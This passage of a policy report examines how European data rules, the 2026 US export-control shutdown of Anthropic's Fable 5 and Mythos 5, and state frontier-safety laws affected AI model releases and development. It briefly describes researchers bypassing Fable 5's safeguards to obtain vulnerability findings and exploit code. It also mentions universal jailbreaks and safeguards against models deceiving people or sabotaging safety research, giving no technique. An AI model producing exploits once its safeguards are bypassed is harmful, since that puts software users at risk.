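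Regulation should also cause fewer withdrawals of existing products at frontier labs than it did among apps. A lab might drop a minor product to save on compliance costs, but it won't abandon the model that brings in most of its revenue. The fall in new apps is a closer parallel to what could happen in research, because labs can't reliably predict which experiments will work. If a rule made experiments so expensive that a lab ran 20% fewer of them, the lab could lose nearly 20% of its discoveries, including some of the best. Few current rules apply to experiments, however, so this is mostly a concern about future rules.

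The dip in innovation just below 50 employees hardly applies to frontier AI firms, which passed any such threshold long ago. A general cost equal to 2.6% of profit would still reduce their reward for research, but competition should weaken that effect. A frontier lab that innovates a little less may lose customers to a rival within months, whereas a French manufacturer would grow a little more slowly. The lab therefore has a strong reason to pay the cost and continue its research.

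The French result about minor inventions may be stronger in AI, at least for releases. A fixed cost for each release would make the smallest updates the least worth releasing on their own, so a lab might combine three modest updates into one large release. Customers would wait longer for each improvement, though the lab's researchers could still use it as soon as it was ready.

The effect Stern found should be considerably stronger in a close race. Suppose the first lab to submit a model with some new ability waits four months for approval, and the next lab waits three. A lab that submits two months ahead of its rival will launch only one month ahead. If it submits three weeks ahead, the rival will launch first. Each lab would then have a reason to let another apply first. The effect on development is smaller, because a lab can use its unapproved model to help build the next one, which a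 maker of heart valves can't do. A lab that launches second could therefore still have the more advanced technology.

If the environmental result carries over to AI, a rule about severe risks should lead firms to do more research on preventing them. That could still slow progress in capabilities, because senior researchers and chips are scarce and some of both might move to safety research. The exception would be safety research that also made models more capable, for instance by making them follow instructions more reliably.

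## Have European rules delayed frontier models?

European rules have delayed some frontier models, but most reached Europe without delay. The best evidence is GovAI's study of 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, from June 2018 to May 2026. The researchers looked for models that arrived in the EU or the UK later than in the United States, or never arrived, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each case.

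The four firms delayed or withheld 11% of their releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. These percentages count a short delay the same as a permanent absence, so they don't measure how long Europeans went without the releases. If every affected release had reached the EU 71 days late, as Claude 3 Opus did in Anthropic's web app, the average delay across all releases would have been about eight days.

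GovAI found 68 cases and tentatively attributes 56 mainly to regulation. Nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that wasn't ready. The remaining three presumably had no clear main cause.

The 68 cases seem to be the sum of separate counts for the EU and the UK. The EU's 11% of 375 releases is about 41 and the UK's 7% is about 26, for a total of 67, which matches allowing for rounding. A model that was delayed or absent in both markets would then count twice, so as few as about 41 different models may have been affected. On this reading, regulation was the main cause of delay or absence in 56 of 750 possible cases (375 releases in two markets), or 7.5%.

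### The models Europeans waited for

Many of the 375 releases were minor, and a delay to a minor model matters little to users who already have a better one. GovAI therefore also checked for delays to whichever model ranked highest at the time on Epoch AI's capabilities index. People in the UK never had to wait for it. The only EU delay GovAI reports for a top-ranked model was to Claude 3 Opus, and it affected the web app but not the API.

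A likely reason for the difference is that the GDPR puts most duties on whoever decides why and how to use personal data. Anthropic decides this for its own web app, while a business that builds a product on the API usually decides it for that product.

A 71-day wait would matter more today because leading models are overtaken sooner. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top position has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus took it from GPT-4 in early 2024, and the median model has kept it for about seven weeks. Someone who waited 71 days for a typical leader would get it about three weeks after a better model had come out. The longest lead since GPT-4's, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months by Epoch AI's count.

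Meta delayed or withheld by far the largest share of its releases, about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* describes two of the larger cases. Meta's chatbots in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram reached the EU 18 months after the United States, and Meta released its Llama 4 models everywhere except Europe. Llama 4 was an open-weight model, so the barrier was Meta's license, which gave no rights to people and companies based in the EU.

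Meta's record also raises the group's average. If Meta made a quarter of the 375 releases, for example, the other three firms would have delayed or withheld only about 6% of theirs in the EU.

### Why privacy law mattered more than the AI Act

GovAI concludes that data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially the rules on training with personal data. Under the GDPR, a name on a public web page is still personal data, and a company needs a legal ground to use it. AI developers can't ask everyone on the internet for consent, so most rely on "legitimate interests", a ground that requires a company to weigh its own interests against those of the people concerned. People can also ask a company to correct or delete their data, which is very hard to do in a trained model.

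When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, regulators hadn't settled how data protection law applied to language models. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators, began to harmonize their interpretations only after the launch, according to *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024). The board published its main opinion on AI models in December 2024. For those two years, a firm that launched in Europe took a legal risk it couldn't estimate well. Firms had good reason to wait, because the uncertainty was likely to clear up and a European launch is easy to postpone.

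Image, audio and real-time video features seem to have faced greater barriers than text, probably because they involve faces and voices. A developer can remove many names and phone numbers from text, but it can't remove the voices from speech recordings and still use them to train a model to talk. Live video also captures bystanders who haven't consented. OpenAI launched its video tool, Sora, elsewhere in December 2024, but it was still unavailable in the EU and the UK in January 2025, when Fortune (2025) listed it with earlier delays to products from Google, Meta, Microsoft and Apple.

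GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU AI Act caused any delays, but the Act had little opportunity to do so. Its provisions on general-purpose models came into force in August 2025, so they covered only the last ten of the study's 96 months, while the GDPR applied throughout. Enforcement of those provisions could not begin until August 2026. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports the researchers' warning that enforcement of the AI Act could create new barriers.

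The Act may also have worried firms before it applied. CEPA, a Washington think tank, described uncertainty over whether the Act's ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools would cover models that can recognize emotion in speech, such as ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode. Any delay this caused was short, since the feature reached the EU in October 2024, about a month after American subscribers got it and several months before the ban took effect.

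### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

The best-known European intervention removed a product people were already using. On March 30, 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the next day. The Garante objected that OpenAI hadn't properly told people it was collecting their data and had no legal ground for training on so much of it. It also said that ChatGPT gave false information about real people and that nothing stopped young children from using it. Ten days before the order, a bug had exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details to other users.

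In April the Garante set its conditions, most of them due by the end of the month. OpenAI had to explain publicly how it used personal data. It could no longer cite its contract with users to justify training on that data, and had to rely on consent or legitimate interests instead. It had to let people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, object to the use of their data and have false statements about them corrected or deleted. It also had to start asking users their age immediately and plan a system for verifying it.

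OpenAI restored the service on April 28, four weeks after the block. By then it had published more about its training data, added a form that Europeans could use to keep their data out of training, and begun asking Italian users to confirm their age. It offered to delete false statements about people but said that correcting them was not yet technically possible.

These were changes to the notices, forms and settings around the model. OpenAI didn't have to withdraw the model permanently or train a new one without Italian data, so the suspension probably had almost no effect on development. But the order showed other firms that a European regulator was willing to shut down a chatbot, which may have made them more careful about their own launches.

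### Similar laws, different regulators

ChatGPT stayed available in the rest of the EU in April 2023, even though the same law applied there as in Italy. Enforcement can evidently matter as much as the text of a law. The UK provides a broader test of this because it kept a close copy of the GDPR after leaving the EU, yet firms delayed or withheld about 15 fewer releases there than in the EU. GovAI attributes this to EU regulators enforcing the rules more aggressively and taking longer to clarify how they applied to language models.

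| Product | United States | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | March 2023 | July 2023 |
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | October 2024 | March 2025 |
| Claude 3 Opus, web app | March 2024 | March 2024 | May 2024 |
| OpenAI's Sora video tool | December 2024 | February 2025 | February 2025 |

The clearest example is Meta, which delayed training its models on Europeans' public posts for longer in the EU than in the UK. It paused its plans in both places in June 2024, after regulators in Ireland and the UK raised concerns. It resumed its British plans within months, after talks with the UK regulator. In the EU it waited until 2025, after the European Data Protection Board had published its opinion.

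Market size can't explain this pattern. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, warns that companies might leave the UK if it imposed requirements they didn't already meet, whereas the EU's larger market gives it more influence. If market size determined release dates, people in the UK would have waited longer than people in the EU.

Language is a better alternative explanation, since a model that works well in English is ready for the UK but may not be ready for Poland. But GovAI attributes only nine cases to non-regulatory causes of any kind. Even if all nine were language problems in the EU, they would explain only nine of the roughly 15 extra cases there.

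Some European officials consider a delay acceptable. Věra Jourová, the EU commissioner who led work on the GDPR, told CEPA that products could arrive a month or two late, or even half a year, if Europe was then sure they were good for people. According to TechRepublic, the European consumer organization BEUC and the privacy group noyb similarly argue that developers should make products that protect their customers' safety and privacy. The four-month wait for Bard gave the Irish regulator time to ask Google for its privacy assessment. Whether such waits are worthwhile depends on how much the products improve in the meantime, which was outside the scope of GovAI's study.

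### Have the AI Act's new powers caused delays?

GovAI found no public release that was late or missing in the EU or the UK in the first five months of 2026. This is probably more than luck. The four firms averaged about 20 releases per five months over the whole study. If each release still had an 11% chance of being delayed in the EU, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no delays in 20 releases would be about 10%. Firms release models more often now than they did in 2018, so luck is an even less likely explanation.

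The EU's powers over general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026. The European Commission can evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine its developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). These powers could make firms more cautious, but the gaps in European availability that journalists have reported since then have other explanations or no clear cause.

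The most relevant case is Gemini Spark, a Google agent that can use a person's browser, saved passwords and logged-in accounts to run errands such as starting a flight booking. *Google adds three features to its AI plans* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google extended Spark to more than 160 countries in July but left out the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the UK and Nigeria. Google gave no reason. The AI Act is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because it isn't the law in Switzerland, the UK or Nigeria. Privacy is a plausible guess, because Spark handles passwords. Europeans can still use Google's other AI tools on the same subscription, so Google is withholding a product rather than a model, and a count of model releases could miss it.

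Apple said its rebuilt Siri would not launch in the EU with iOS 27 because of demands that it give rival assistants the same access to its phones as Siri has. The dispute is about the Digital Markets Act, not the AI Act. The Commission had rejected all of Apple's proposals, including one for an 18-month rollout.

Other Europeans have waited because a developer limited access everywhere. The EU's cybersecurity agency got access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 three months after the first selected partners did, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). Some of the strongest barriers now come from the US government. In June 2026 Anthropic shut off two models in response to the US export-control directive, and OpenAI confined the limited release of a new model to the United States, as Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of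 new model to US only* (2026) reports. GovAI suggests that US national security concerns may now be a greater obstacle for Europeans than regulation.

Four months is too short to judge the effect of the AI Act's powers. Firms may still be waiting to see how the Commission uses them, and the first large fine could change their behavior more than the powers have so far. Meta released Muse Wonder in October. Constantin (2026) points out in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that Meta would owe the EU less documentation if it published the model's weights under a genuinely open license.

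Changes to other laws could matter as much. Markeviciute notes in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that the EU is considering the Digital Omnibus, a package that would make its data rules easier for AI developers to work with. The EU is also reviewing its copyright rules, and strict new ones could cause further delays.

### How strong is the evidence that regulation was the cause?

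A firm's public explanation for a delay may be incomplete, since blaming regulators sounds better than admitting to a chip shortage or a product that works poorly in German. Still, at least 23 of the 56 cases that GovAI attributed to regulation would have to be wrong for regulation to be the main cause of fewer than half of the 68 cases.

A firm may also delay a launch to pressure lawmakers. This suspicion is strongest for Meta, which had the most delays and publicly complained that European regulation was unpredictable. It is weaker for Anthropic, since a company trying to make Europeans angry about the GDPR would be unlikely to sell them the same model through its API. A firm might also solve a real legal problem slowly because the delay is politically useful. The law would then have caused the delay, but the firm could have shortened it.

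The study could also understate the effect of European rules because it measures delay from the American release date. If a firm held back a launch everywhere until its European paperwork was ready, the model would come out in Europe and the United States on the same day, and the study would record no delay. A count of late releases would also leave out a model that reached Europe on time but without its camera or voice features, unless the researchers counted those features separately.

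None of this evidence measures development pace. A European delay could slow development mainly by reducing a firm's income, and that loss is small. If Europe provides a fifth of a model's revenue and the model sells evenly for a year, a 71-day delay there would cost about 4% of the model's revenue for the year, and less if European customers paid for the firm's older model during the delay. Only 11% of releases were affected in the EU, so the average loss across all releases would be about 0.4%.

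Privacy law could affect development more by limiting training data. Meta's pause kept public posts by its EU users out of training for about a year. Meta argued that without them its models would understand European languages and culture less well. If so, the law made the models slightly worse for Europeans even after their release in Europe. The effect on general abilities such as coding was probably negligible, because Meta had so much other data.

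## What did US government interventions in 2026 do to model releases?

In June 2026 the US government forced two of Anthropic's models offline and asked OpenAI to hold back a third. Most users lost access for two to three weeks, much less than the 71 days Europeans waited for Claude 3 Opus on the web. But the restrictions affected Americans as well as foreigners.

### From a voluntary order to a shutdown

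The government was mainly worried about hacking. In April, Anthropic had limited its first Mythos model to Project Glasswing, a group of companies and agencies that used it to fix weaknesses in their own software. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) traces the dispute over access to that release.

On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for reviewing the strongest models. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". A developer could let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the developer and officials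 would choose together. The order doesn't limit the time between that release and the public one. This part of the order doesn't authorize agencies to require a license.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, which are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was generally available, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to Glasswing partners.

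At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that evening.

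The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. After two weeks of negotiation, Lutnick let approved organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26. He lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on June 26 to only around 20 companies that the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The general release followed on July 9.

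| Model | Who went without it | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Everyone | June 12 to July 1 | 19 days |
| Mythos 5 | The approved US organizations (foreign partners waited longer) | June 12 to June 26 | 14 days |
| GPT-5.6 | Nearly everyone outside a small approved group | June 26 to July 9 | 13 days |

### How a letter to one company took a model away from everyone

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, can privately tell a company that it needs a license for a particular transaction. This notice, called an "is-informed" letter, takes effect without a public rule or comment period. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that the letter to Anthropic had not gone through an interagency review and didn't need one, according to S&P Global (2026). An ordinary license application goes to the State, Defense and Energy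 departments as well as BIS.

When a company gives controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States, export law can treat this as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The letter therefore applied to a Canadian engineer in San Francisco as well as to a customer in Toronto.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed foreigners in the United States. Business customers made this harder, because one API connection can serve thousands of people whom Anthropic never deals with directly. The threat of prosecution reported in the headline of PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* was another reason for caution. With so little time, the only safe way to comply was to switch the models off. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model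 disappear* argues that officials knew this and wanted Fable 5 off the market for Americans too.

The legal basis was weak in several places. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two new claims: that an AI model is itself a controlled technology, and that using one remotely counts as an export. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and a bill in Congress would give BIS the power to regulate remote access. One of the rules Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but the letter covered foreigners of every nationality.

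Commerce's best reply would probably be that a foreign lab can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it enough questions, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this argument would work, because export rules exclude a program's machine-readable code from deemed exports, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the original code from it.

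An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, and the government lifted the controls a week later. Even a firm with a strong case can't expect much help from the courts that quickly. A firm that won after three months would probably get back an outdated product.

### Was it a justified emergency step?

Loveless, an export lawyer, sets out the case for the directive in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. If officials think a bypass could give foreigners dangerous hacking abilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical question later. Lutnick wrote that he feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). One official told Politico that the government turned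 to export controls only after pleading with Anthropic for hours to cooperate.

Anthropic replied that the bypass was minor. It said every other model it tested on the same task could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. If so, shutting off Fable 5 did not deny Chinese intelligence any capability described in the Amazon report. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, but more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter.

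However, a minor bypass could have been the first sign of a more serious one. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model, and Fable 5 was the same model with safeguards. Anthropic also expected that someone would eventually find a "universal" jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. These risks are a reasonable argument for a short suspension while experts investigated, but a much weaker one for a 19-day suspension, because comparing Fable 5 with other models on the tasks in one report should take far less time.

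One official gave Axios a different reason, that the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, perhaps within weeks. This reason fits the length of the shutdown better, but it would apply to any model with similar abilities, whether or not anyone had bypassed its safeguards.

Critics also suspected a grudge against Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labeled a supply-chain risk in March after the company tried to limit military uses of Claude. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* lists that dispute among the possible causes, along with the Amazon report and a claim that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without permission. A grudge is less likely to be the main explanation because the government also restricted GPT-5.6 two weeks later, and OpenAI had signed its own contract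 with the Pentagon.

Anthropic could hardly have predicted the directive. It had spent the weeks before launch testing Fable 5's safeguards with the US government and others, and the letter gave no details of the concern. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to every lab would essentially halt new releases. Officials didn't apply it that strictly. Four weeks later they allowed the general release of GPT-5.6, even though no developer can guarantee that its model can't be jailbroken.

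### Lost availability without clear signs of slower development

Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Since the model had been out for only three days, this probably counts everyone who could have used it. They could still use Claude Opus 4.8, a very good model, so most of them lost only Fable 5's improvements over it. The suspension was harder on companies that had already built Fable 5 into their software. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Greenberg Traurig warned them of interrupted service and noted that switching models could require new checks on security and data handling.

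The shutdown hurt Anthropic partly because of its timing. If Fable 5 had the typical seven weeks before a better model appeared, the 19-day shutdown took up nearly 40% of its time as the leading model. Some of the harm continued after July 1. To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests. It stops the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before.

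We can estimate the delay to GPT-5.6 unusually well because OpenAI disclosed when it had planned to launch. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on June 26 that the company had been planning an open launch that day, in a post quoted by the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The government's request therefore delayed the general release by 13 days. OpenAI had some use for the extra time, since it planned two more weeks of human testing before the wider launch.

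The directive to Anthropic could have slowed development in a way that European delays did not, because it stopped foreign employees from using the new models at work. They went without Mythos 5 for two weeks, until the June 26 letter exempted them. If half of Anthropic's researchers were foreign nationals and each worked 10% more slowly with an older model, the company would have lost 5% of two weeks' research, or less than a day. A longer ban on internal use could slow development much more, especially as AI does more of the research.

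Development showed no clear sign of slowing afterward. Anthropic introduced Claude Sonnet 5 at about the time Fable 5 returned, and METR's October assessment found that Anthropic's development was much faster than a year earlier. Neither fact rules out a loss of a few days, but both fit Chatham House's view that restricting models just before release doesn't slow frontier development.

Safeguards probably took more of researchers' time than the shutdown did. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on Fable 5's cyber safeguards by moving staff from other teams. The directive came later, so it can't have caused the move. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. That is equivalent to about 1,000 chips running for a month,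 a small fraction of what a large pre-training run uses.

### What the firms changed

In return for its models, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. According to Anthropic's account of the settlement, it offered officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to help with the tests, and a significant amount of computing power. Some of this was not new, since the government had been testing Anthropic's models for nearly two years.

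Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. A jailbreak would score higher if it unlocked abilities that other tools lack, worked on many tasks, took little effort to turn into an attack, or was easy to find. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first criterion. A shared scale could make another sudden shutdown less likely, but only if the government agreed to use it.

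OpenAI had been previewing GPT-5.6 with government officials for a month before launch, but had not expected them to approve each customer. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI called the arrangement a "short-term step" and objected to its becoming the long-term default. The company's schedule nevertheless resembled the one in the executive order, with a month of government access, then a release to trusted partners, then a public release.

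Other developers may follow the same schedule. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, suggests that developers consider allowing for up to 30 days of government access in their release plans. The delay to a release could be shorter than that, because the government could review a model during the developer's own tests, which took a month after training for Model A in the earlier example. The delay would be longer if officials wanted to test the finished safeguards, which developers tend to complete late. Any period reserved for trusted partners would add further time.

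Foreign customers also have a reason to change their plans. Froman points out that they must now choose between American models they could lose at any time and weaker alternatives, many of them Chinese. If enough chose the alternatives, American labs would have less revenue to spend on their next models.

### The framework nobody can read

The White House announced on August 3 that it had finalized the voluntary framework. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House had not disclosed the document, the testing metrics or the date when companies would start using the framework. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records and reached an agreement with the government in September, but in early November the administration still declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration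 Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The public therefore knows little beyond the text of the June order, which doesn't define a covered frontier model. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that it is unclear who has seen the framework, which models it covers, and whether a firm that takes part may still share its models with foreign governments. The last question matters in Europe and the UK, whose agencies want to test the same models.

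Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that large companies have read the framework, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A large lab can therefore plan its next launch around the review, while a smaller one may not know whether its model is covered. The smaller lab can't count on the rule becoming clear later, because the government may never publish it.

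There is a case for keeping the framework's hacking tests secret, since publishing them would help developers train their models to pass and might show attackers what the government considers most dangerous. But this doesn't justify hiding the basic procedure. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the tests classified while publishing a threshold, based on computing power or capability, so developers know whether they face a review.

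### Is this licensing in practice?

After Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI had clearance to release GPT-5.6, a White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted," and pointed to the executive order's clause on licensing. But that clause limits only what agencies may do under the order's own section on frontier models. Another clause preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws, and Commerce used those powers against Anthropic. The order therefore protects developers much less than the official implied.

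Critics on both the left and the right call the result a licensing system. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, describes it as informal licensing without consistent rules or firm limits on state power. The liberal Center for American Progress agrees but accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

Kessler's July testimony is good evidence for the critics. When a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next lab to come forward, Kessler answered that any lab ignoring the path in the June order now knows BIS can restrict its models. According to Techopedia, Lutnick also called Altman to warn him against releasing GPT-5.6 without prior approval.

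For 18 days, "licensing" was the literally accurate term for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because Anthropic had to apply for a license before any foreigner could use them. The term fits GPT-5.6 less clearly, because OpenAI received no such order and could legally have launched on schedule. But it would have risked getting the same letter as Anthropic, whose flagship model was still offline that day. For a leading lab with a model that is unusually good at hacking, government approval has become necessary in practice.

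The known cases involve only two companies, and in each case the government was worried about hacking, so they don't support a broader claim about AI models in general. Export controls may be useless against open-weight models, because the rules exempt software that is already widely available and nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded.

A formal licensing law would be more predictable, but it could easily be slower. The wait for GPT-5.6 was 13 days, while the medical devices in Stern's study took about two years to get approval. Anthropic still wants binding rules that apply equally to every frontier developer. The Atlantic Council proposes public criteria for restricting a model, a written finding that Congress would see within 48 hours, and a 30-day limit on emergency orders. The time limit would not have shortened the Fable 5 shutdown, which lasted 19 days.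 Public criteria would have helped Anthropic more, because it could have tested the model against them before launch.

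## Have frontier-safety laws changed how firms develop models?

Frontier-safety laws have changed what firms publish and what a state can sue them for, but there is little sign so far that they have changed how firms train models. California, New York, Illinois and the EU now have laws that mainly require firms to assess severe risks from the most advanced models and disclose how they manage those risks. None of these laws requires a firm to get a license, whereas the June 2026 directive to Anthropic did.

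### What the laws require

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these larger developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and release a summary of their tests for catastrophic risk with each new frontier model. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without real human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control.

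A smaller developer with a model above the threshold must also publish basic information and report serious incidents, but the act's penalties apply only to large developers.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act, strictest tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^25 operations, or chosen by the EU's AI Office |
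| Minimum revenue for main duties | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
| Outside evaluation | Optional | Optional | Part of the code, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

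Illinois' SB 315 has the same reporting deadlines as California's SB 53 but also requires outside evaluation, according to CSIS. California's legislators added a similar requirement to their bill in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. New York's legislators also dropped theirs.

The EU AI Act also has a lower tier for general-purpose models trained with more than about 10^23 operations. Their developers must document the models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers in the strictest tier must also evaluate their models, reduce severe risks, report incidents and maintain good cybersecurity. The EU's rules cover harms that the American laws leave out, such as large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.

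The Act describes these duties so broadly that the EU drew up a voluntary code of practice with specific measures. A firm that signs the code can follow it to show that it obeys the Act, while a firm that doesn't sign has to show this another way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed by August 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The leading Chinese developers didn't sign either.

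The American penalties are tiny for a frontier firm. Anthropic spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on computing, so a $1 million penalty equals about 13 minutes of that spending. The EU's 3% penalty would be nearly $2 billion for a firm with $65 billion in revenue. If fines were all that mattered, firms would take the European law far more seriously.

### New practices and old ones written down

Much of what these laws require was already common. In SB 53, the California legislature acknowledged that the major developers published safety frameworks voluntarily, and justified the law by saying their reporting wasn't consistent enough. A 2025 comparison by Oxford researchers, cited by CSIS, found that the firms' existing frameworks closely matched the safety measures in the EU code. When Anthropic published a separate framework for SB 53 in December 2025, the company acknowledged that much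 of it described what it had been doing for years.

Leading labs were also publishing risk summaries before SB 53, in the long safety reports, often called system cards, that they released with their models. The law lets a firm comply by including the required information in one of these reports.

Some duties were new for most firms, including the quarterly summaries of risks from internal use. Large developers also have to report critical safety incidents. They can't retaliate against safety staff who warn the authorities about a catastrophic danger, and they must give those staff an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company, with monthly updates on any investigation.

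Nobody outside the state government can yet tell how much these duties have changed how firms develop models, because the incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives them, will begin publishing anonymized annual totals in 2027.

The main purpose of SB 53 is to produce evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving officials ways to check their claims. Basic questions remain open, including how much detail a framework needs and how officials should sort through incident reports. A law like this could work as intended without changing any training runs, if the evidence helped legislators write a better law later.

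Outside testing has also expanded, but little of that is due to state laws. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release, as Anthropic and OpenAI already did. In September 2026, six companies signed a White House commitment that includes independent audits and stronger internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Both arrangements are voluntary. If a lab hires more safety evaluators next year, it will be hard to know whether it did so because of California's law, the White House commitment, its customers or its own concerns about the model.

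The direct cost of compliance is probably small. A lab that employed 50 people full-time on these laws at $1 million each would spend $50 million a year, or about 0.1% of what Anthropic spends on computing. That estimate seems generous, since the work is largely paperwork. Anthropic also supported SB 53 while the legislature was considering it, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, and its support suggests that it didn't expect the law to be a heavy burden.

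### Making a firm keep its own promises

The part of SB 53 most likely to affect development is the requirement that large developers comply with their own safety frameworks, so a firm now faces a penalty for breaking promises that used to be voluntary.

The first public test came within six weeks, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. In its safety report, OpenAI said this was the first launch it had treated as "High" risk in cybersecurity, although it had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law. The group said OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards at that risk level against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that these safeguards applied only under narrower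 conditions, but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

Enforcing a framework that a firm wrote for itself is difficult because both sides in a dispute like this one could be sincere. Prosecutors can test a precise promise more easily than a vague one, so firms have a reason to make their frameworks vaguer or to promise less. SB 53 allows this, and only requires a firm that changes its framework to publish the new version within 30 days and explain the change.

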